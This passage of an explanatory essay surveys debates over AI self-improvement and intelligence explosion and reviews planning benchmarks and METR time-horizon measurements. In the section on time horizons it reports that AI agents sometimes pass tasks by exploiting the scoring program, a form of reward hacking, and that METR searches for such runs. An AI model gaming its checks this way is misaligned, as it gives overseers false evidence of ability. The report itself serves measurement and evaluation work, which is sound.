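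Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has reached a similar conclusion. In late 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. The second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

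Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than models do, not just better starting knowledge. People learn calculus and programming from far less data than models need, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for either. He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which weakens LeCun's example of the teenage driver. Sutskever says that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive.

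Part of what current methods lack may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the algorithm then applies that one score to every step. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says a developer could get the same results without them, only more slowly. He regards generalisation as the deeper problem and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss.

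He expects current approaches to improve for a while and then "peter out", and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thinks the problem is solvable, since people are proof that such learning is possible. He gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, which means about 2030 to 2045 counting from the interview. He allows that it could be harder if neurons do more computing than scientists think. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that his company had raised $7 billion and might soon reveal its first product, but that isn't evidence that he has solved the problem or changed his dates.

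One of Sutskever's historical points supports the view that progress will be fast. He says no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, which he equates to about two of today's. If testing the missing principle takes similarly little computing power, automated researchers could try many candidates. But he thinks ideas are now scarcer than computing power, so the benefit would depend on whether the models can come up with good ones.

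### Patel and Karpathy on learning at work

Before Patel became a leading advocate of the fast view, he wrote one of the clearest arguments against it. In a June essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described trying to use language models for his own work. After perhaps a hundred hours, he rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their failure to improve bothered him more than the scores. His human editors had got better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, whereas a model lost what it had learned at the end of each session.

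Patel argues that improving a model's prompt is like teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practise. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Summaries of past sessions don't solve the problem either. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Developers can change the weights with more reinforcement learning, but then they have to build practice tasks for every part of the job.

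Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people's learning does, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree and models are improving at both. In support, he roughly calculated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. If models learned as much from the same amount of computing as the best people do, they would already be far more capable than humans. Greenblatt expects companies to make up for this inefficiency by giving models huge amounts of practice, and probably to fully automate AI R&D before they eliminate it.

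Patel expected the problem to take time. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed with much of the essay but moved the second date up to the end of 2028, because automated coders and then automated researchers would speed up the search for a solution. Patel has since largely accepted this reasoning, though GPT-6 still can't do the job he used as a test in the essay, which was to edit his videos and, after six months, understand his channel as well as a human editor would.

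Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several things that agents were missing. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that they also lacked intelligence, couldn't use ordinary computer software well, and were weak on problems unlike anything on the internet. He thinks they rely too heavily on memorized knowledge and would like to remove most of it, leaving a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. But he considered all of these difficulties "surmountable", and he was already using coding agents every day. He estimated that AGI was about a decade away, based on intuition after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

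Karpathy's view of AI agents changed within months. In October he complained that the industry was passing off "slop" as amazing, but on 26 December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and might be ten times as powerful if he used the new tools properly (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up pretraining research. He expects the next few years of language models to be "especially formative", according to Geo News' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported that by October he was describing a small group of professionals who see "the curve going vertical" while most see only a modest benefit.

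In those statements he revised his opinion of coding agents but not his date for AGI. The new opinion and the old date are compatible up to a point, because an agent can transform programming and still be unable to learn an accountant's job. But his ten-year estimate was based on how long a list of problems would take to solve, and he now works on a project meant to shorten that time.

### Whether progress has answered the sceptics

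The standard reply to these arguments is that larger models or reinforcement learning have overcome supposed limits before. In mathematics, models went from unreliable multiplication in 2023 to solving open problems in 2026, without anyone adding a separate world model or a new theory of generalisation. On this view, the remaining failures resemble those in arithmetic in 2023, and a critic who says one of them shows that something essential is missing has to explain why it differs from the failures that disappeared.

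Sceptics answer that models pass tests because developers train them on tests of the same kind. Sutskever has heard that all the AI companies have teams that write new tasks for reinforcement learning, and he thinks these teams draw, perhaps unintentionally, on the benchmarks they want to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly, this would produce a model that scores highly but fails at ordinary work. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. It introduces a second bug, and when he points that one out, it brings back the first.

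This answer explains benchmark scores better than it explains new mathematics, because nobody could have trained a model on solutions that didn't exist yet. But companies have trained models on an enormous amount of other mathematics, so the discoveries are consistent with models being like Sutskever's first student, who became very good at one subject by practising it for 10,000 hours. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers need to test models on kinds of task that no company has prepared them for.

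Companies may not need models that learn as efficiently as people if they can train them on every kind of task that matters. Each kind takes far more practice than a person would need, but a company pays for that practice once and can then run millions of copies of the model. This approach works less well for work that is hard to turn into practice tasks, such as learning what a particular editor's audience enjoys, and for work that changes faster than the company can retrain the model.

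Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't settle the matter either. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually dispute the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything, because it may depend on collecting data in other fields. Faster improvement in Anthropic's models, he says, gives people who already believed in such a limit no reason to change their minds. He finds the limit plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a side.

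## The case that self-improvement will be gradual

People who expect gradual self-improvement agree with Patel that AI already helps to build better AI, but they doubt that this will suddenly accelerate progress. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Gradualists mostly accept the first claim but dispute the predicted speed.

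### Naam on weak feedback

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the rise of solar power and batteries well before most people, made the case for gradual self-improvement in September 2026 on Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith. He accepts that AI makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He thinks AI is already superhuman at some games and is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics, and he expects it to do research without people eventually. But he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he doubts it will become that strong without a major conceptual breakthrough.

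One of Naam's reasons is that real research is harder than benchmark tasks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours, while the equivalent length for OpenAI's own research tasks was about 15 minutes, according to the company's records. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. But AI that did research without people would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months. Failures would add up, much as in LeCun's formula for long answers, so the strength of Naam's point depends partly on how good models become at correcting their own mistakes.

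He also argues that each gain takes more work than the last. Suppose researchers need 100 experiments to double a model's efficiency and 300 to double it again. If the first doubling lets the company run experiments twice as fast, the second will still take one and a half times as long as the first. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used an economic model and also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith himself thinks the debate depends entirely on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

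Better software does not by itself make chips, electricity or money more plentiful. If a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make the team only twice as fast. To go faster still, the team would need more chips or experiments that use less computing power. AI might help design such experiments, but Naam expects diminishing returns there too.

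In September, Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which weakens that argument, at least for one company. It weakens his main conclusion less, because a single doubling of the pace, followed by steady progress, is what we would expect from strong but limited feedback. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

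A company might try to make up for weak feedback by using many more agents. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* responded to the idea that huge numbers of agents could drive an intelligence explosion. He found that extra agents help solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder problems, where the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that few experiments exist, and most of the disagreement is about far more agents than those experiments used. One of his charts, for example, extrapolates to a billion agents. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the model was also new, so it is hard to tell how much the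 number of agents contributed.

### Salvaggio on the "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A model can't improve just by running repeatedly, because something has to indicate which changes are improvements. A company that automates this step is betting that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement. Salvaggio thinks models cannot yet produce signals of equal quality for every part of their own design. The "self" that improves is therefore better understood as a larger system that includes the tests and the people who choose them.

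Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed beside its own speaker, which soon produces only a howl. A company's agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas, while improvement needs variety. He accepts that a company might learn to automate variety too, but he says that is a very different problem from having many agents work on tasks that a computer can grade.

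As evidence, he describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The experiment is a realistic but small test of research judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor list it in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies.

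The microphone comparison fits a model that trains only on its own output better than it fits an AI company. Every experiment at a company adds information that the model didn't already have, including that an idea was wrong. Salvaggio's objection is more useful for identifying the work that people still do, such as choosing the questions and deciding when to start again. It doesn't show how much that work slows the company down, since a few people might supply enough judgement for a very large number of agents.

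### Erdil and Kokotajlo on a software-only singularity

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The two disagree about how far the feedback can go, but they agreed on far more than Patel had expected. Their main disagreement is about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil puts at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

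Erdil attributes most of the difference to how much each of them believes in a "software-only singularity", meaning self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, apart from data that AI generates. An explosion would require better AI to keep finding ways to get more research out of the same chips until efficiency had grown by many factors of ten, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability. In the conversation, he put it at 10–20% over the next three years.

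Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expects limitations, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away" soon afterwards, leaving AI that can learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

Two people could agree about the first of these steps and still reach very different overall probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that both give an 85% chance that companies automate AI research in time. If one gives a 65% chance that a large acceleration follows and the other gives 20%, their overall probabilities are about 55% and 17%. Evidence that AI can do research therefore will not settle the dispute. The two sides also need evidence about how much faster progress becomes once AI does the research and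 the supply of chips stays the same.

Erdil doubts that there will be an explosion, but he thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. In an earlier interview with Patel, he gave a date of about 2045 for AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does. The two milestones may not be identical, but his expectations seem to have moved earlier. For 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

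Both men say that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and they are right that no single outcome would settle their disagreement. If there is no explosion before 2029, Erdil's forecast will be favoured by at least 1.6 to 1, since he gave that outcome an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it less than 50%. An explosion before then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1. They agree that even the lower probability justifies a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and they disagree about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

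### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor start from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI might transform society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because so many things have to go right before a better model leads to a useful change in the economy.

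*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides of the same name, Narayanan gives an example of each. The large language model is an invention, a new method with new capabilities. A code editor built around one is an innovation because it turns those capabilities into a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people change how they work to take advantage of it. A model can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

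According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan said in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be an exception to this pattern. By July 2026 he was more cautious. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He did not predict such an explosion, and he still maintained that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

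In September 2026, Narayanan explained why he didn't think an explosion was close. Responding to Anthropic's chart of how much of its AI R&D Claude leads, he warned against equating automated tasks with faster progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. But people would still do the work between tasks, such as deciding that a strange result deserves another week of work, and this would limit the speed of the whole process.

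Narayanan raises a further problem that doesn't depend on what AI can do alone. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if researchers who all use similar models end up with similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether AI companies will have this problem. His team ran the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites, but he leaves its results out of his argument because better models may soon overcome the weaknesses it found.

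### Adoption inside an AI company

Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't have to slow self-improvement, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. A law firm has to wait for a product, check that it keeps clients' secrets and persuade its partners to trust it. At an AI company, the people who build the model work alongside the people who use it, and they can change the model or how they work when the two don't fit.

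Anthropic reports that its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots for the next two years, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. Invention, product development and adoption all took place within a few years at one company. Smith notes that adoption can also be fast in other industries once a technology becomes worth using. He cites research in which productivity rose quickly wherever people adopted electrification and computerised machines.

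Forecasters made this argument before coding agents existed. A comment on the LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to contribute to AI R&D somewhat before it contributed to the wider economy. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

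This reply defeats the argument from slow adoption, but not Naam's or Erdil's arguments. A company that adopts its own models immediately still has to find harder ideas with a limited number of chips. Narayanan's point about the work between tasks also applies inside an AI company, at least while people there choose the projects and judge the results. Slow adoption could still matter indirectly. AI companies buy chips with money from customers and from investors, who will fund them in advance only while they expect customers to come. If other industries take decades to find AI useful, that money may run short.

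Narayanan treats a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, as a special case. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people many chances to notice problems and step in. A closed loop would remove those chances, and he thinks regulators should focus on it rather than on how much computing power a company uses.

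## Whether AI systems plan or repeat familiar plans

An examiner can test whether a system is planning or reciting by renaming everything in a familiar problem or by making the problem longer. People who hold the fast view expect renaming to have little effect on a good model's performance, and they expect each generation to manage longer plans than the last. People who think current methods lack something essential expect success to fall sharply when the words are unfamiliar and to collapse beyond some length. Marcus's theory gives the clearest reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar words, since only a system that operated on variables would solve a puzzle equally well whatever its pieces were called. Gradualists can accept either result.

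### A three-block problem

Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades, consists of blocks on a table. Suppose there are three blocks, with C on top of A, and B standing alone. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. The solver may move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another such block.

Three moves are enough, but the order matters. After taking C off A, a solver could put A on B and achieve half the goal, but it would then have to undo that move to get B onto C. The table shows a plan that works, along with the same problem in meaningless words.

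| | Ordinary words | Meaningless words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. | C zorps A. A and B are brill. B and C are fenny. |
| Goal | A is on B, and B is on C. | A zorps B, and B zorps C. |
| Move 1 | Put C on the table. | Grack C to brill. |
| Move 2 | Put B on C. | Grack B to C. |
| Move 3 | Put A on B. | Grack A to B. |

A full version would also state the rules in the new words, for example that only a fenny object can be gracked. Most people would find the right-hand column harder. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves, does equally well on both columns because it never uses the meanings of the words.

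The examiner makes the problem longer by adding blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501, and ten have almost 59 million. But a solver can always succeed without searching by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method takes at most two moves per block, though finding the shortest plan is much harder.

### Renamed problems and external checkers

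In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published PlanBench, a set of tests that covers writing plans, checking them and revising them after an unexpected event. Its Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks each, and the shortest plan that solves each one has at most 16 steps.

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 solved 106 Blocksworld problems written in a formal planning language but only 3 when misleading words replaced the ordinary ones. Most people they tested could solve ordinary Blocksworld problems. The researchers concluded that the models' occasional successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

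Reasoning models changed these results but did not remove the gap. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks. So although the model was nearly perfect at five blocks, it either had not learned a method that works for any number of blocks or could not carry one out reliably.

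In Kambhampati's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, the language model only suggests plans, and a separate program checks every move against the rules. If a move is illegal or the plan misses the goal, the program reports the fault and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that pass. The checker can't supply a plan itself, so the system may run out of attempts before the model finds a correct one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld but only about 10% on the renamed version.

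A flawed plan can also be a useful starting point. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to a classical planner called LPG, which repairs a candidate plan step by step. Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't plan but can help a system that does.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar case about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reached a much larger audience. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose length they could control. One was a version of Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides. In river crossing, several people and their bodyguards share a small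 boat, and nobody may be with another person's bodyguard unless their own is there too.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using less computing. Reasoning models did better on medium-length puzzles. On longer ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks as before.

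Critics raised two objections within days, most prominently Alex Lawsen in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The first was that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the fifteen-disk answer needs over 300,000, several times the 64,000 or so that the models could produce. Some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. Lawsen found that models could write a short program that printed the full solution.

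His second objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. The researchers had counted these unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models.

The second objection is correct, so the longer river crossings don't count as evidence. The first explains only the failures on the longest towers. Ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models already failed at that size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by having models solve the tower a few moves at a time. The models still failed at around eight disks, although they easily solved river crossings with over 100 pairs when a solution existed. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of planning, since many textbooks contain one.

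The evidence still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand. That is a real limitation, but it tells us more about execution than about planning, because the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi even when they had the full method and had nothing left to plan. The collapse to zero needs no special explanation either, since LeCun's formula predicts one for any model that makes occasional mistakes and never recovers from them.

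### Language models against classical planners

For most of 2025, classical planners still clearly outperformed language models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a widely used planner, in five domains. The models did well on simpler tasks but struggled when a plan had to coordinate scarce resources, and even the best model did not plan robustly.

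The strongest evidence that this has changed comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers, who have since extended their results to a 2026 model, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, parcel delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not write a program to search for the answer, and a validator checked every plan. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the test again.

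| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for finding good plans of any length. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than it did when they used ordinary names, and came within three problems of it when the names were random. Renaming still reduces the number of problems solved, but the loss has shrunk from nearly all of them to about one in seventeen. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, which the score doesn't reflect.

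A model might do well on renamed problems because it recognises the original domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never the other four. If recognition explained the score, the model should have lost much more in the unrecognised domains. It lost seven problems in each group, out of 104 it had solved in the recognised domains and 141 in the others. This is good evidence against simple recall, though the counts are noisy because the model had only one attempt per problem. In parcel delivery, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with random names.

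Language models still have some of their old weaknesses. In Rovers, where several planetary vehicles must divide up sampling and photography, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the older planner LAMA solved 34. Gemini also did worse than all three planners at scheduling a lift. The language models did best in domains with repetitive plans, such as making sandwiches for children with allergies.

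The comparison also counts any valid plan as a success, even if it takes more steps than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the method that always works, which is to take every block down to the table and rebuild. This is a sensible and familiar method that people use too, so success at 400 blocks shows careful execution more than foresight. Classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. They also need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

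Even so, these results refute the strong claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems with complete written rules. They also count against the claim that performance collapses at a fixed, modest plan length. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, which the models Apple tested could not have done. The results are weaker evidence against Marcus's claim about variables, because performance still drops when the names in a problem are changed, and a system that operated on variables would show no such drop.

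A sceptic's best remaining explanation is that a model might have practised this kind of puzzle enough to become very good at it, disguised or not. It would then resemble the student in Sutskever's example who spent 10,000 hours on competitive programming. Planning problems are well suited to reinforcement learning because a validator can check any plan automatically, and developers can easily generate renamed versions. The test used new problems, but they came from the competition's existing domains, which are public.

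### Time horizons on longer tasks

Outside puzzles, most of the evidence comes from agents doing software work, and METR's time horizons are the usual measure. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The curve behind these numbers also explains why the 80% horizon is so much shorter. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall steadily each time the human working time *t* doubles:

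ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β · log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls. Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.4, so its odds of success fell by about a third each time task length doubled. If this shallow curve held at higher success rates, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring very high success rates, such as 99%, would take many more short tasks than METR has.

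In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph built on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. The objection is fair for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. But an agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that its failures come more from being unable to do some kinds of work than from losing track partway through a task.

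It is unclear whether reliability is improving as fast as the headline 50% time horizon. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but commenters on the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* thought 80% horizons had grown more slowly than 50% horizons since o3. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%. Noise in the 50% estimates, which depend more on long tasks, may explain the gap.

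METR's suite has very few long tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the number of long tasks at 31, up from 14, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks are in the 16-hour range. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, too few remain to show where it would fail. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

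The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon more than twice as long or less than half as long. The doubling time might also change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which he couldn't test.

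Another difficulty is that agents sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before it settles the scores. On the longest tasks, a few of these decisions could matter a lot. METR makes six attempts at each task, so five tasks give 30 runs. Suppose an agent passes 18 runs, six of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts and 40% if it doesn't, which are on opposite sides of the 50% line. Cheating might require a plan, but it wouldn't show that the agent could plan the task itself.

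### Messier tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR itself had described: the tasks have no other agents to work with or against, few tight limits on resources, and few mistakes that do lasting damage. Planning matters most in the conditions that these tasks mostly leave out. An agent that can undo any mistake can succeed by trying things until one works, without thinking ahead.

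A review of METR's original paper, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes how METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Messiness hurt AI agents more than people, but the agents improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. METR's *Notes* summarises separate work in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success at only about 9 minutes on Google's own research tasks, even shorter than his figure for OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

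On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

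Models did much worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter a great deal for forecasts of automated research but are less informative about planning, because a system can be good at reaching a goal and bad at choosing a worthwhile one.

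### Why finishing is only indirect evidence

A person who spends a week on a program probably has to plan, because nobody can hold the whole job in mind at once. METR notes that AI agents take fewer actions than people, often writing in one go code that a person would build up in stages, and that they look fewer things up. A model that has seen hundreds of similar programs may need little more than memory for a task that a person would have to break into parts. Where memory isn't enough, the agent can run the code, read the error and try again. The harness may also supply some of the plan, such as by telling the agent to write a list of steps and tick them off.

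A long task is more than a series of short ones, though. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent that completes a week of such work is revising its actions as the situation changes, which is one part of planning. Planning also means choosing a good sequence of actions in advance, and a final score can't show whether the agent did that or relied on patient trial and error.

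### A test that could decide the question

To distinguish planning from repeating familiar plans, researchers would have to invent domains after a model's training had ended, with rules that differ from those of every existing puzzle. They would write each problem once in ordinary words and once in meaningless ones, and the solutions would range from five moves to a thousand. Some moves would be irreversible, and no all-purpose method like clearing the table would work. Halfway through, the examiner would change the problem, for example by closing a route or removing a piece. The model could reason without a time limit but could not run code or test a move before committing to it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is a partial precedent, but its players also have to discover the rules, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

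Running classical planners on each problem would measure how hard it is to search, and having people work on the shorter problems would measure how much the unfamiliar words and rules hurt human performance. If a model matched the planners on problems of every length, its performance dropped no more than people's did when the words changed, and it repaired its plan after the interruption, the claim that it only repeats familiar plans would be false. If it did well in the 2023 competition's domains but failed on ten-move problems in the new domains, practice would better explain its present scores.

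## Whether AI systems have common sense

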